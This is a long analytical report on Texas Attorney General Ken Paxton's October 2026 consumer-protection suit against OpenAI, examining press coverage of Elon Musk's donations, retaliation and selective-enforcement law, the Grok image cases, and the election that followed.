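Klibanoff's first article went online at 2:44 p.m. on the day of the suit. The subheading described Altman and ChatGPT as top competitors of Musk, "the tech billionaire fueling Paxton's U.S. Senate campaign". Her opening paragraph called the suit the latest in a "flurry" and noted that Paxton was running for the Senate.

She did not mention Musk again until the seventh paragraph, after the accusations and the proposed injunction. There she repeated that he was Altman's competitor and Paxton's backer, and added that Texas had taken no action against him over Grok, while California was investigating. She did not write that these facts were connected or quote anyone who thought so. OpenAI had not yet replied to her.

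The Tribune then revised the article, and the Gilmer Mirror, an East Texas newspaper, reprinted the longer version as *Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI* (2026). In it, Klibanoff calls Musk a "tech trillionaire" and the "largest single donor behind Paxton's Senate campaign", at nearly $200 million, and adds that he left OpenAI in 2018 amid a bitter conflict with Altman, started xAI and later sued. Adding Musk's personal grievance to his commercial interest strengthens the implied motive. But the Mirror printed no subheading, so its readers saw no mention of Musk until the seventh paragraph.

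Some of the new background is wrong or incomplete. Klibanoff puts Musk's 2024 claim at $1.5 billion, although by the spring of 2026 he was seeking more than $100 billion. She writes that the dismissal cleared the way for ChatGPT "to dominate the market", but Musk's own companies had put its share at 80 percent or more the year before. His companies also still had an antitrust case against OpenAI in Fort Worth, but a reader would conclude that his legal fight with it was over. That case was more relevant to a story about a Texas lawsuit than a quarrel from 2018 was.

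The phrase about the largest donor also blurs a legal distinction. Musk's money went to super PACs, not to the campaign itself.

The Texas Tribune (2026) was blunter in June, before Musk's money arrived, when it called Paxton's technology suits "a useful campaign tool". Even that described the suits' effect, and a suit can help a campaign whatever the reason for filing it.

### Outlets that mentioned the campaign but not Musk

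The Washington Examiner, a conservative outlet, ran its 24 October story under two headlines that both mention the campaign. The milder one, *Paxton sues OpenAI as Senate campaign nears end* (Hallas, 2026), appears in search results and on social media. In the headline on the page itself, Paxton sues "as campaign races to win over voters". The word "as" means only that the two things happened at the same time, but the second headline comes close to presenting the suit as part of the effort to win votes.

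The Examiner is skeptical of the suit itself. Its summary says Paxton "sought to blame OpenAI for how people use the platform", which shifts responsibility from the company to its users. Neither the headlines nor the summary mentions Musk.

Florida's suit got more favorable coverage. In June the Washington Examiner wrote in a headline that Florida's attorney general was suing "over deceptive practices that endanger people". The headline treated the accusation as fact and left out politics, although Florida was also electing its attorney general in November. The two states' filings share some of their harshest passages, so the accusations alone are unlikely to explain the difference in tone. Timing might help explain it, since Florida sued five months before the election and Texas sued eleven days before it, and Paxton was also a much more prominent candidate.

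Smalley, writing for the cybersecurity news site The Record on 26 October, described Paxton as "locked in a close Senate race" and mentioned his other suits against technology companies in the same sentence. Her readers could reasonably suspect that he was suing for votes, but she did not mention that his main outside backer sold a competing chatbot.

### Outlets that mentioned neither

Some outlets presented the suit as ordinary law enforcement. *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*, from the legal news service Law360, attributes the suit in its summary to "the Texas attorney general's office" without naming Paxton. The headline of *Texas sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety claims and alleged harm to minors* (2026), from FOX 4 in Dallas, also names Texas rather than Paxton. This wording is legally accurate, because the state is the plaintiff, but it leaves out the candidate.

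The Dallas talk-radio station WBAP put Paxton first in its headline, *Paxton Sues OpenAI And Sam Altman Over Suicide Claims* (2026). The longer headline on the page adds his demand for a "ChatGPT Ban For Texas Kids". The picture came from the website of the Dallas Express, an online newspaper, so the story may have come from there too. The summary lists the suicide claims, the penalties and the safety reviews. This was probably the most useful framing for Paxton, since it credited him by name with protecting children and did not suggest that he or anyone else might gain from the suit.

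The Russian business newspaper Kommersant also left out the campaign and Musk in *Техас подал в суд на OpenAI за недостаточную защиту от рисков ИИ* (2026), but it reported that other states had already sued or investigated OpenAI, citing Alabama's investigation as an example. Klibanoff did not mention the other states in either version.

At least one commentator discussed the suit on its merits. In his online newsletter article *Texas's lawsuit raises credible concerns about OpenAI's misleading safety claims*, Hetzscholdt (2026) found the complaints about safety claims and the protection of minors credible, but judged that several allegations lacked strong evidence or had legal weaknesses. He thought regulators elsewhere could use the case as a model if they added independent technical audits and proportionate remedies. His summary does not mention Paxton's motive.

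The table lists the coverage by date. Five entries cover only the headline or the headline and summary, which are all that many readers see.

| Outlet, October 2026 | Part compared | Campaign mentioned | Musk mentioned | Rivalry with Altman mentioned | OpenAI's reply included | Other states' action mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas Tribune, first version (Klibanoff), 23rd | Full article | Yes | Yes, in the subheading | Yes, as competitors | No reply yet | No |
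| Law360, 23rd | Headline and summary | No | No | No | No | No |
| Texas Tribune, revised version (The Gilmer Mirror), 24th | Full article | Yes | Yes, in the seventh paragraph | Yes, with its history | Yes | No |
| Washington Examiner (Hallas), 24th | Headlines and summary | Yes, in both headlines | No | No | No | No |
| WBAP, 24th | Headline and summary | No | No | No | No | No |
| Kommersant, 25th | Full article | No | No | No | Yes, in paraphrase | Yes |
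| FOX 4, 26th | Headline | No | No | No | No | No |
| The Record (Smalley), 26th | Full article | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Hetzscholdt's newsletter, 26th | Headline and summary | No | No | No | No | No |

### What Paxton and OpenAI said

Paxton's stated reasons all concerned OpenAI's conduct. In a press release, his office blamed ChatGPT for shootings, suicides, addicted children, the "public humiliation" of professionals and users' loss of critical thinking skills. It attributed the harm to OpenAI's drive to win in AI and make large fortunes. In a statement that Kommersant translated into Russian, Paxton promised to protect Texans from harm caused by AI and to ensure that powerful technology companies were not above the law.

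None of Paxton's published remarks explains why he sued that week or addresses Musk. That means little, because Bloomberg Government had found that his press staff rarely answered reporters' questions. They probably would not have denied a connection with Musk even if there was none.

OpenAI replied in time for the Tribune's revision. A spokesperson told reporters that the company worked with experts to reduce risks and build more safeguards, and that it was committed to working with Texas and other states on policies "that apply to the entire AI industry — not just one company".

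Those last words are the closest OpenAI came to complaining of unfair treatment. They could be an allusion to xAI, but they also fit the injunction Texas wanted, which would hold back only OpenAI's new models. OpenAI would have had reason to make the same complaint even if Musk had given no money to help Paxton, because at least nine other states had sued it. Kommersant left the phrase out of its paraphrase, so its readers saw only an offer to cooperate.

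OpenAI is usually quick to accuse Musk. Wilts and Swift (2025), in *Musk takes US OpenAI feud deep into Texas*, reported that it accused him of "waging a campaign of lawfare", or using lawsuits as a weapon, when his companies brought their antitrust case. Kwon was just as hostile in his April 2026 letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. According to ArcaMax, a site that republishes news articles, he wrote that Musk had "reached new lows" and cited a New Yorker report that Musk had hired investigators to compile opposition research on Altman.

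OpenAI is not known to have made any such accusation about Paxton's suit before the election. It may have had no evidence, and it had good reason to stay polite to an official who was asking a judge to restrict its main product. It could also still raise the matter in court.

ActBlue, the Democratic fundraising platform, was far less restrained when Paxton sued it in April, suing him in federal court and alleging a political motive, The Texas Tribune reported. ActBlue pointed out that Paxton had started undercover investigations of its platform the day after Talarico announced that he had raised $2.5 million in 24 hours. That one-day gap is more suspicious than the thirty days between Musk's second large gift and the OpenAI suit. But Paxton had first opened an investigation of ActBlue in December 2023, long before he or Talarico was running for the Senate. ActBlue also risked little by calling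 a Republican official partisan, whereas OpenAI has to deal with officials of both parties.

### No known comment from Musk or Talarico

Musk, Talarico's campaign and advocacy groups on either side are not known to have commented publicly on the suit before the election. Musk had reason to keep quiet, since praise from him would have drawn attention to what he stood to gain.

Talarico's apparent silence is harder to explain. On 20 October he accused Musk of trying to buy the Senate seat, and three days later Paxton sued Musk's competitor. Talarico had already attacked Paxton over AI. CBS News' *James Talarico says Ken Paxton is "lying to the people of Texas"* (2026) reports on a September interview in which he objected to an AI advertisement that put words in his mouth. He promised not to use AI in his own advertising. Perhaps he thought that criticizing the suit would look like defending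 an AI company against parents, in a state where voters were turning against the industry. He may also have agreed with parts of the suit.

### Two facts side by side

The Tribune correctly states in its subheading that Musk competes with Altman and that he paid for much of the advertising that supported Paxton. Readers expect facts in a subheading to matter to the story, so most will connect the two. This lets a reporter on deadline suggest a motive she cannot prove, without making a definite accusation that Paxton could answer.

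A reader can fairly infer a conflict of interest. Whatever Paxton's motive, his official decision to sue OpenAI could benefit Musk, whose money Paxton's candidacy depended on. This doesn't show that Musk asked for the suit, that Paxton hoped for a reward, or that Paxton wouldn't have sued without the money.

At the foot of the same article, the Tribune similarly disclosed that Meta, one of the companies Paxton had sued, had supported the Tribune financially within the past five years. The disclosure lets readers judge for themselves, without implying that Meta influenced the article. The sentence about Musk can do the same. But a subheading gives information more prominence than a background note at the foot of an article, because it tells readers what the story is about.

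A different pair of facts, equally accurate, would have suggested a different motive. The suit would have looked routine if Klibanoff had written that Paxton sued OpenAI nine days after eight other states did. It would have looked like campaigning if she had written that he sued in the first week of early voting and had also sued other companies before the primary and the runoff.

Her comparison with Grok is more informative than the subheading because it concerns how Texas treated two companies, not only who supported whom. But an attorney general can investigate without announcing it, so a reporter can usually establish only that Texas had taken no public action. It would also help to know what the states that sued OpenAI before Texas had done about Grok. If most of them had left xAI alone without comparable support from Musk, Texas's inaction would look less suspicious.

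Leaving Musk out also has a drawback, especially in describing the proposed hold on new models. Readers who don't know about his part in the Senate race will see an ambitious safety measure, but they may not see that it would delay OpenAI while xAI and other competitors kept releasing new models.

Klibanoff's Tribune article quoted "litany of harms" and "insatiable quest" from the press release as the words of Paxton's office, and the Examiner put the first phrase in a headline. The Week's *Florida sues OpenAI, says ChatGPT harms kids* had quoted both phrases from Florida's suit in June. The Tribune did not mention this, so a reader who had just learned about Musk's feud with Altman could easily take the harsh language as a sign of Musk's influence. Kommersant reported that other states had acted but did not mention Musk. None of the four full articles in the table covered both Musk and the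 other states' actions.

### What reporting could establish influence

To show that Musk influenced the suit, a reporter would need evidence about the decision to file it. The most direct evidence would be messages about OpenAI between Musk's advisers and Paxton's office or campaign. Dated drafts of the petition, or the date of the contract with the outside lawyers, could show whether work on the case began before Musk's gifts in September. Someone from Paxton's office might know who proposed the hold on new models and whether anyone there had suggested a case against xAI.

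In its reporting on the primary, Bloomberg compared Paxton's two unrequested opinions with past practice and showed, without a confidential source, that he had departed from his office's routine. That departure is stronger evidence of his motive than the fact that an opinion suited his campaign.

A reporter could test the motive for the OpenAI suit by reading Paxton's petitions against Meta, Snap, Roblox and other technology companies. If he has often asked judges to hold back new products until an outside evaluator approves them, the same demand against OpenAI would be routine for his office. If he has asked for this only in the OpenAI case, he would need to explain why, though he might have copied the demand from Florida.

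Isenstadt's account of the negotiations over Musk's gifts came out before Paxton sued. No reporter is known to have since asked the people involved whether OpenAI ever came up.

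## What a political motive would change in court

A political motive is not a general defense to a lawsuit by a state. It would help OpenAI only if the suit were retaliation, meaning Paxton sued to punish the company for protected speech, or selective enforcement, meaning he unlawfully applied the law to OpenAI but not to others. Filing the suit in return for money would be bribery, a crime that prosecutors, not OpenAI, would have to prove.

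### Media Matters v. Paxton

Paxton had already used the DTPA against a critic of Musk, and federal judges stopped him. On 16 November 2023 Media Matters, a liberal group that monitors conservative media, published an article about X. Its reporter Eric Hananoki showed advertisements for Apple, IBM and other companies next to antisemitic posts, and wrote that Musk had endorsed an antisemitic conspiracy theory. Musk called the article a fraudulent attack and promised a "thermonuclear lawsuit". Stephen Miller, an adviser to Donald Trump, then wrote on X that fraud can be a crime and that there were many conservative state attorneys general, and Musk replied that this was interesting.

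X sued Media Matters and Hananoki in a Texas federal court on 20 November. The same day, Paxton's office announced an investigation of Media Matters for possible fraud. The office then served a civil investigative demand for records of the group's internal operations, the funding of its work on X, and its communications about Musk's purchase of the platform. Paxton said in an interview that his office had learned about Media Matters from Musk's lawsuit and the news reports about it. Federal appeals judges Edwards and Henderson later wrote opinions on the investigation in *Media Matters v. Paxton* (2025).

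A public complaint from Musk seems to have been enough to make Paxton act in 2023, without any private request. Media Matters, an interested party, also notes that two of Paxton's former deputies, Judd Stone and Chris Hilton, led the firm that represented X. That doesn't prove that the firm and Paxton's office coordinated.

Media Matters sued Paxton in Washington, D.C., in January 2024. Judge Amit Mehta blocked the demand that April, and the appeals court upheld his injunction on 30 May 2025.

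A plaintiff claiming retaliation has to prove that the First Amendment protected its speech, that the official's response would deter a person of ordinary firmness from speaking again, and that the speech caused the response. Media Matters' reporting on X was plainly protected. To show the effect on its work, Media Matters submitted sworn statements that its editors had declined two of Hananoki's articles and that other groups had limited their cooperation.

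The judges relied mostly on Paxton's own words as evidence of his motive. His press release showed that he had opened the investigation in response to the article. He called Media Matters a "radical anti-free speech organization" and urged other attorneys general to investigate it too. Edwards also quoted a 2016 brief in which Texas supported Exxon Mobil against the attorney general of Massachusetts. Texas had argued there that exactly this kind of demand from a state could silence a company.

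The ruling is a weaker precedent on motive than it looks. Paxton did not dispute in the trial court that his investigation was retaliatory, and the appeals court held that he had forfeited the point. So the judges never had to weigh the evidence against an innocent explanation, which Texas would certainly offer in a case about OpenAI.

Henderson agreed with the result for a narrower reason. Paxton could not enforce the demand without a court order, so she regarded most of the group's self-censorship as self-inflicted and relied instead on its loss of cooperation with others. The Supreme Court has since made such cases easier to bring. In April 2026 it unanimously let a religious nonprofit sue in federal court over the New Jersey attorney general's demand for donor information, as the law firm Sidley's *Supreme Court’s First Choice Decision May Expand Federal Court Options* explains.

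The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) also sent Media Matters a demand connected to the same article. A judge blocked it in August 2025 after finding "retaliatory animus", according to Techdirt's *Federal Judge Delivers Judicial Smackdown To FTC’s Politically Motivated Attack* (2025). The dispute was still in the courts in February 2026, when the ACLU of D.C. (2026) and others filed a brief supporting that finding.

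### The ActBlue ruling

Media Matters had faced an investigation, whereas OpenAI faces a lawsuit. In June 2026 Richard Stearns, a federal judge in Boston, ordered Paxton to stop pursuing his DTPA lawsuit against ActBlue, the Democratic fundraising platform. Stearns (2026) concluded in *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* that Paxton had sued to punish ActBlue for raising money for Talarico.

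Stearns first had to decide whether he could interfere. Under a doctrine called Younger abstention, federal courts usually leave a state's enforcement case to the state courts. A narrow exception covers cases brought in bad faith, and Stearns thought the evidence of bad faith was overwhelming.

The timing impressed Stearns most. By February 2026 Paxton's office had not demanded documents from ActBlue for 18 months. The day after Talarico announced his $2.5 million in donations, a state investigator used a prepaid card and a false name to give $5 through ActBlue. Paxton then sued on 20 April, five days after Talarico filed his quarterly fundraising figures. Texas attributed the suit to a New York Times article of 2 April about legal advice ActBlue had received. Stearns didn't believe this, partly because Talarico's filing was closer to the date of the suit and partly because Paxton's lawyers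 admitted that they had not checked the article against the underlying memos.

Paxton's lawyers also struggled to explain how ActBlue had harmed consumers. At a hearing, they offered little beyond the principle that Texans want businesses to keep their word. Stearns added that Paxton had a history of retaliatory suits, such as the Media Matters case, and had done nothing about similar complaints against WinRed, ActBlue's Republican counterpart. *Ken Paxton sued by Democratic donor platform ActBlue* (Klibanoff, 2026) reports that the day before the ruling, Democrats on a House committee tried to subpoena Paxton for ignoring their questions about WinRed but lost on a party-line vote.

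Paxton's public remarks strengthened the case against him. On the day he sued, a podcast host asked whether the lawsuit could produce information about the whole country. "I love that question because I am running for U.S. Senate," he replied. His fundraising emails called ActBlue the Democrats' "shadowy" network and mentioned the sums it had raised for Talarico.

The order was only a preliminary injunction, and no higher court reviewed it. Law Commentary's *Federal Judge Blocks Paxton’s ActBlue Lawsuit, Citing First Amendment Retaliation* notes that such an order is not a final ruling that Paxton violated the Constitution. Texas appealed, arguing that Stearns had wrongly blocked a state fraud case (Law360, *Texas AG Asks 1st Circ. To Revive ActBlue Suit*). Paxton moved to drop the appeal on 20 November, after losing the election (Raw Story, *Failed MAGA Senate candidate cuts last lifeline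 on splashy lawsuit*, 2026). Three days later, ActBlue (2026) announced that he had dismissed his claims with prejudice, so Texas cannot refile them.

One part of Stearns's reasoning might not have survived the appeal. He wrote that once a plaintiff has made its case, the official can still win by proving he would have acted the same way without the protected speech. But in a footnote he refused to let Paxton use that defense because, he said, it applies only when government employers discipline their staff. Courts have often allowed it in other kinds of cases, and it would be Texas's best answer to a retaliation claim by OpenAI.

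### What OpenAI would have to show

OpenAI would first struggle to identify the speech that Paxton was punishing. The usual suspicion is that he sued to help Musk, but favoring a donor is not the same as punishing a speaker, and competing with Grok is not speech. In the Media Matters case, favoring Musk and punishing a speaker coincided because the group had criticized Musk's company.

OpenAI countersued Musk and asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to investigate him. The First Amendment protects lawsuits and petitions to officials, so OpenAI could cite both as protected activity. But no evidence connects either one to Paxton's decision to sue, and both had been public for months by then.

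The suit also concerns a company's assurances that its product is safe. Unlike Hananoki's article, these are commercial speech, which the First Amendment does not protect when it misleads. Paxton accused Media Matters and ActBlue of deceiving consumers too, but Edwards found no evidence that Hananoki had set out to mislead anyone, and Stearns held that ActBlue's work was political rather than commercial. OpenAI sells subscriptions to Texans and advertises to them, which is conduct the DTPA ordinarily covers.

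OpenAI could separately argue that ChatGPT's answers are protected speech and that a judge cannot forbid some of them. That argument would not depend on Paxton's motive.

| | Media Matters, 2023 | ActBlue, 2026 | OpenAI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected activity | Reporting on X and Musk | Raising money for Democrats | Possibly its legal disputes with Musk |
| Action by Paxton | Investigation and demand for records | Lawsuit | Lawsuit |
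| Timing | Same day as X's suit | Five days after Talarico's fundraising report | Nine days after eight states sued, four days into early voting |
| Paxton's remarks | Called the group "radical" | Linked the suit to his campaign | Blamed OpenAI for shootings, suicides and addiction |
| Alleged harm to Texans | Possible deception about advertising on X | Broken promises about screening donations | False assurances of safety, with a death in Texas as an example |
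| Similar action by others | Missouri's attorney general also took an interest | Congress and Trump also sought investigations | At least nine other states had sued |

Stearns preferred the explanation closest in time to the ActBlue suit. That reasoning would not help OpenAI much, because the other states' suits and the first reports of Musk's gifts came within days of each other. A campaign email or interview in which Paxton linked the OpenAI suit to Musk or to something OpenAI had said would be most likely to help, but no such remark is known.

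If Texas has a stronger case on the merits, OpenAI would also find it harder to prove retaliation. In criminal cases, the Supreme Court requires anyone alleging a retaliatory prosecution to show that the prosecutor lacked probable cause. At least one federal appeals court has extended that rule to civil lawsuits by governments. If other courts did the same, OpenAI would have to show that Texas had no reasonable basis for suing.

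OpenAI might also struggle to find a favorable court. The judges in Washington and Boston had jurisdiction over Paxton because his office had sent its demands there, but his office is not known to have sent OpenAI a similar demand in California before suing. In 2022 the federal appeals court for the western states rejected a retaliation claim against him by Twitter, now X, which he had investigated after it banned Trump. The court found that Twitter had been too vague about how the investigation affected its speech.

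A federal court in Texas may be more promising than it sounds. In a case involving Jolt Initiative, a voter registration group, Texas argued that the Younger doctrine ruled out an injunction (*Texas response to plaintiffs motion for preliminary injunction*, 2025). Stearns cites the court's 2026 decision as another finding of bad faith, because Paxton could not show any hope of winning.

### Selective enforcement and Grok

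To show selective enforcement, OpenAI would need to identify a company in a similar position that Paxton had spared, but it would not have to identify speech that he punished. Musk's xAI, since renamed SpaceX Super Intelligence, is the obvious comparison.

Grok offered image generation and editing to all users in December 2025. By January people were using it to "undress" women and children in photographs. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Demands Action from xAI* (2026) cites an analysis that counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive images an hour over 24 hours. Malaysia and Indonesia temporarily banned Grok, and xAI restricted the image tools to paying users.

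A bipartisan group of 35 attorneys general wrote to xAI in late January with demands summarized in the D.C. Attorney General's *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood of Nonconsensual, Sexually Explicit Images Generated By Grok*. They acknowledged that xAI's changes seemed to have reduced the number of such images, but wanted assurances that the safeguards worked and would last. They also warned that Grok's output might break civil and criminal laws. California's attorney general opened an investigation.

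It is unclear whether Paxton signed the letter. Klibanoff wrote on the day of the OpenAI suit that Texas had taken no action against Musk. No Texas investigation or lawsuit over Grok had become public by early December 2026.

The first known state lawsuits over the images came from Virginia and Oregon on 23 November. Both states have Democratic attorneys general and sued under consumer-protection laws, Rankin reported for the Associated Press in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (2026). Virginia alleged that Musk's companies had misrepresented their safeguards, including in statements X made in January about new limits on editing pictures of real people. Users could still make such images through Grok's separate app and website. Virginia is seeking $2,500 for each willful violation and the profits from the conduct. According to The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX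 for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026), Virginia also claims that Musk himself led the decision to use sexual content to attract users.

SpaceX Super Intelligence replied that it had acted promptly when "bad actors" misused the tool, that such images had no place on its services, and that it reported offenders to the police.

Virginia's legal theory closely resembles Texas's theory against OpenAI. Both states allege that an AI company promised safeguards it did not have, and that children suffered as a result. Paxton could have adapted the January complaints into a DTPA suit as easily as he adapted Florida's complaint. A Texas AI law in force since 1 January 2026 also forbids distributing a system with the sole intent of producing child sexual abuse material or unlawful deepfakes. "Sole intent" would be hard to prove because Grok has many other uses, but the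 law shows that the legislature cared about these harms.

Texas could point to differences between the cases. Many of the people in Grok's images had never used Grok, so they were not obviously consumers its owner had deceived. Texas cites deaths in its case against OpenAI. ChatGPT also has far more users, and an enforcer with limited staff may reasonably start with the largest company. Size can't fully explain the choice, though, because Paxton had investigated Character.AI and sued Discord, which are both much smaller than OpenAI.

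Even if OpenAI found a very similar company that Paxton had not sued, that might not be enough. In United States v. Armstrong (1996), Black defendants in Los Angeles said that federal prosecutors had charged them with crack cocaine offenses because of their race. The Supreme Court required evidence both that prosecutors had spared similar people and that they had acted for a forbidden reason, such as race, religion or the exercise of a constitutional right. The defendants could not see the prosecutors' files without some evidence that prosecutors had spared similar people of other races. Courts apply much the same test to civil enforcement, and the reasons they usually forbid do not include rivalry with a donor.

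People who do not belong to a protected group can bring another version of this claim. In 2000 the Supreme Court let an Illinois homeowner, Grace Olech, sue a village that had demanded a 33-foot strip of her land for a water connection but asked her neighbors for only 15 feet. Such a plaintiff must show that the government had no rational basis for the difference. OpenAI would struggle to show that, because the deaths, its size and the other states' suits are all rational grounds for treating it differently.

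The usual reply to a complaint of unequal enforcement is that enforcers have to choose whom to pursue. In 2008 the Supreme Court gave the example of a traffic officer on a busy road who tickets one speeding driver and lets the rest go. The ticketed driver was still speeding, and courts don't ask the officer to justify the choice. This argument is weaker when an enforcer repeatedly spares the same party, and weaker still if that party is funding the enforcer's election campaign. But one uninvestigated company is weak evidence of a pattern.

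Texas also looks less unusual when compared with the other states that sued OpenAI. Arizona, Idaho and Kansas sued OpenAI in October and had signed the January letter to xAI, according to the local news site Morristown Minute. None of the nine states that sued OpenAI before Texas is known to have sued over Grok. Party may explain which companies the attorneys general sued better than Musk's money in Texas does, because eight of those nine states' attorneys general are Republicans and the two who sued Musk's companies are Democrats.

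If OpenAI did prove selective enforcement, it could get its own case dismissed. A court would not order Texas to sue Musk's company.

### Bribery and official acts

The main federal bribery statute covers federal officials, so it does not apply to Paxton, who is a state official. Federal prosecutors instead charge state officials under laws against extortion, fraud and corruption in organizations that receive federal money. For campaign money, they have to prove a quid pro quo, meaning both an official act and its exchange for the money.

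The official act would be easy to prove. In 2016 the Supreme Court threw out the conviction of Bob McDonnell, a former governor of Virginia who had accepted more than $175,000 in loans and gifts from a businessman and arranged meetings for him. The Court held that arranging a meeting is not enough by itself, because an official act is a decision or action on a specific matter that involves a formal exercise of government power. Suing a company in the name of Texas meets that definition. An official can also commit the crime by promising the act, even if he never performs it.

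The exchange is much harder to prove. In McCormick v. United States (1991), the Supreme Court held that a campaign contribution amounts to extortion only if the official takes it in return for an explicit promise to act or not to act. The justices reasoned that politicians constantly do things that please their donors, often around the time they ask for money, so if timing were enough, nearly every elected official would be guilty. Donors also look for candidates who already agree with them, so one would expect officials to make decisions their donors like after a gift, even without a bargain.

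Political contributions can lead to corruption charges even when they go to an independent group. Prosecutors charged Senator Robert Menendez of New Jersey in 2015 partly over a doctor's large gifts to a super PAC, and the judge let those charges go to trial. After the jury failed to agree, the judge acquitted Menendez and the doctor on the counts about political contributions because prosecutors had not proved an explicit exchange. In 2023, a jury convicted Larry Householder, a former speaker of the Ohio House. A power company had paid about $60 million through a nonprofit he secretly controlled, and he had pushed through a law to rescue the company's nuclear plants. Prosecutors in that case had recordings, text messages and testimony from insiders.

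Nothing comparable is known about Musk and Paxton. Musk's money went to groups that Paxton may not legally control, and published accounts of the negotiations mention no official act. A prosecutor would need a witness, a message or a recording to show that Paxton agreed to sue. A gift made after the suit would prove even less, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that the law on organizations receiving federal money does not cover a reward that nobody agreed on beforehand.

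Texas's own bribery law requires more proof when the alleged bribe is a political contribution. Prosecutors must prove an express agreement with direct evidence, so a jury may not infer one from the order of events. They must also show that the official would not have acted without the money. That would be very hard to prove here, because at least nine other states sued OpenAI without comparable help from Musk.

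### State rules on campaigning with public resources

Texas also restricts the use of public office in elections, whether or not anyone pays for it. The ban on political advertising that Paxton enforced against school districts, described by Bloomberg Government, is in the state's Election Code and applies to local bodies such as districts, cities and counties. State agencies come under the Government Code, which forbids them to spend their money to support a candidate. It also forbids a state officer to use his official authority to affect the result of an election or for any other political purpose.

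Read literally, the words about political purposes could cover many decisions by elected officials. But an attorney general has a legal duty to enforce the DTPA, so it would be hard to show that suing OpenAI was a political act rather than ordinary enforcement. A separate criminal law punishes an official who misuses government property or staff to gain a benefit. Prosecutors could use it if, for instance, state employees had written campaign material or campaign staff had chosen the filing date. There is no public evidence of either.

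Paxton's February press release, which attacked Cornyn by name, comes closer to breaking these rules than anything in the OpenAI case. His office's October release criticized a company rather than a candidate.

Even a violation would probably not help OpenAI, because these laws penalize the official but do not provide for dismissing a lawsuit he filed.

### Why a politically timed suit can proceed

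The filing date does not affect whether OpenAI deceived Texans. OpenAI made its statements about ChatGPT before Paxton sued, and waiting until December would not have changed whether they were true. The plaintiff is the State of Texas, so the case does not end when Paxton leaves office.

Courts accept that officials often have several motives. In a retaliation case where the same-decision defense applies, an official who disliked the speaker can still win by proving that he would have sued anyway. As evidence, Texas could cite the suits that other states filed first and Paxton's long record of suing technology companies, most of which do not compete with Musk.

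Motive becomes more important when the legal claim is weak. In the ActBlue case, Stearns treated the lack of clear harm to consumers as evidence that Paxton had another motive. OpenAI could argue similarly about the SCOPE Act count, since the act may not cover ChatGPT. That argument would be harder to make about the DTPA count if Texas can identify specific safety claims that OpenAI knew were false.

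The political background may help OpenAI most in arguing against the hold on new models. A judge has more discretion over whether to grant an injunction than over whether a violation occurred, and OpenAI could ask why Texas wants to delay only its products. The judge could refuse the hold and still let Texas seek penalties for deception.

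## The November elections and who inherits the case

James Talarico defeated Paxton on 3 November 2026. CBS News projected the result before midnight in *James Talarico wins Texas 2026 Senate election, flipping seat for Democrats* (2026). In a brief concession speech, Paxton congratulated Talarico and said he would pray for him to "do good for Texas and this nation" (Birenbaum, 2026).

Texans had last elected a Democrat to the Senate in 1988, Nicole Cobler (2026) reported for Axios in *Talarico flips Texas Senate seat in historic Democratic breakthrough*. Trump had carried the state by nearly 14 points in 2024. Besides Paxton's race, Republicans lost the governorship, the attorney general's office and every other statewide race on the ballot, according to Klibanoff and Mahajan (2026) in *Democrats seize power in Texas, ending decades of GOP dominance*.

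### What the spending achieved

Paxton lost, although outside groups supporting him spent about $239 million by Mesa's count, more than the Senate Leadership Fund had predicted in 2025. Mesa's headline calls Musk's midterm giving wasted, and Porter's calls it a failure.

They are right if the aim was to hold the seat, but the advertising may still have had an effect. Republicans without Paxton's scandals lost on the same night, so it was a very bad year for his party, and he might have lost by more without Musk's money. The money may also have lost him some votes, because Talarico had campaigned partly against wealthy donors' influence and Musk gave him a famous example.

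Adam Piper, who runs the Republican Attorneys General Association, called the November election the worst for Republicans since 1974. He told NPR's *New wave of Democratic attorneys general may reshape the justice system* (2026) that the party needed better candidates "at the top of the ticket". He also wanted other Republican committees in Washington to follow his association's example and be "good stewards of resources". Piper named neither Paxton nor Musk, but his remarks fit the Texas Senate race, in which outside groups spent heavily on a candidate who party leaders had feared would lose. Musk had given Piper's association $2 million, less than a hundredth of what he provided for that race.

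There is little reason to think the suit against OpenAI affected the result. Paxton filed it after early voting had begun, and a single lawsuit can't explain the defeat of a statewide ticket. Nicole Cobler wrote that Talarico campaigned mainly on the cost of living, public schools and wealthy donors, and Paxton mainly on immigration enforcement and conservative policies. Piper blamed the unpopularity of the rest of his party. Data centers may have mattered more than chatbots, but Paxton's suit didn't concern them.

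### Nathan Johnson

Nathan Johnson, a Democratic state senator from Dallas who has worked as a corporate litigator, will be the next attorney general. He beat Mayes Middleton, a Republican state senator from Galveston, by more than five percentage points (*Attorney General-elect Nathan Johnson says he’ll scrutinize Paxton’s tenure*, The Gilmer Mirror, 2026, reprinting Klibanoff's 1 December interview for the Texas Tribune). Middleton had campaigned as "MAGA Mayes" and promised to use the office to support Trump. Johnson takes over in January 2027 and will be the first Democrat in the job in almost 30 years (Klibanoff, *Nathan Johnson wins Texas attorney general’s office in big upset*, 2026).

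Johnson wants to focus on consumer protection, antitrust enforcement and child support, which he says Paxton neglected in favor of partisan causes. The consumer protection complaint is hard to reconcile with Paxton's settlements with Meta and Google, unless Johnson means the office's more routine work against scams and price-fixing. Johnson attributed his victory to voters' desire for good governance (Asch 2026, *Texas’ new attorney general wants to focus on consumer protection*).

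During the campaign, he had already contrasted himself with Paxton on technology companies, saying "I'm not going to be selective in my enforcement" in Axios' *Texas AG candidate unveils "AI audit" plan* (2026). He acknowledged that Paxton had pursued many large ones, but said that Paxton "leaves alone anyone affiliated with Elon Musk". Paxton's office did not respond to Axios.

Johnson was a candidate attacking the incumbent, so his word alone is weak evidence. The article's date is more useful, because Axios published it on 21 August, before Musk's adviser called the Senate Leadership Fund and two months before Paxton sued OpenAI. If Johnson was right, Paxton was sparing Musk's companies before Musk put serious money into the Senate race. The different treatment of Grok and ChatGPT would then look more like the result of an old political friendship than a service Musk paid for in September.

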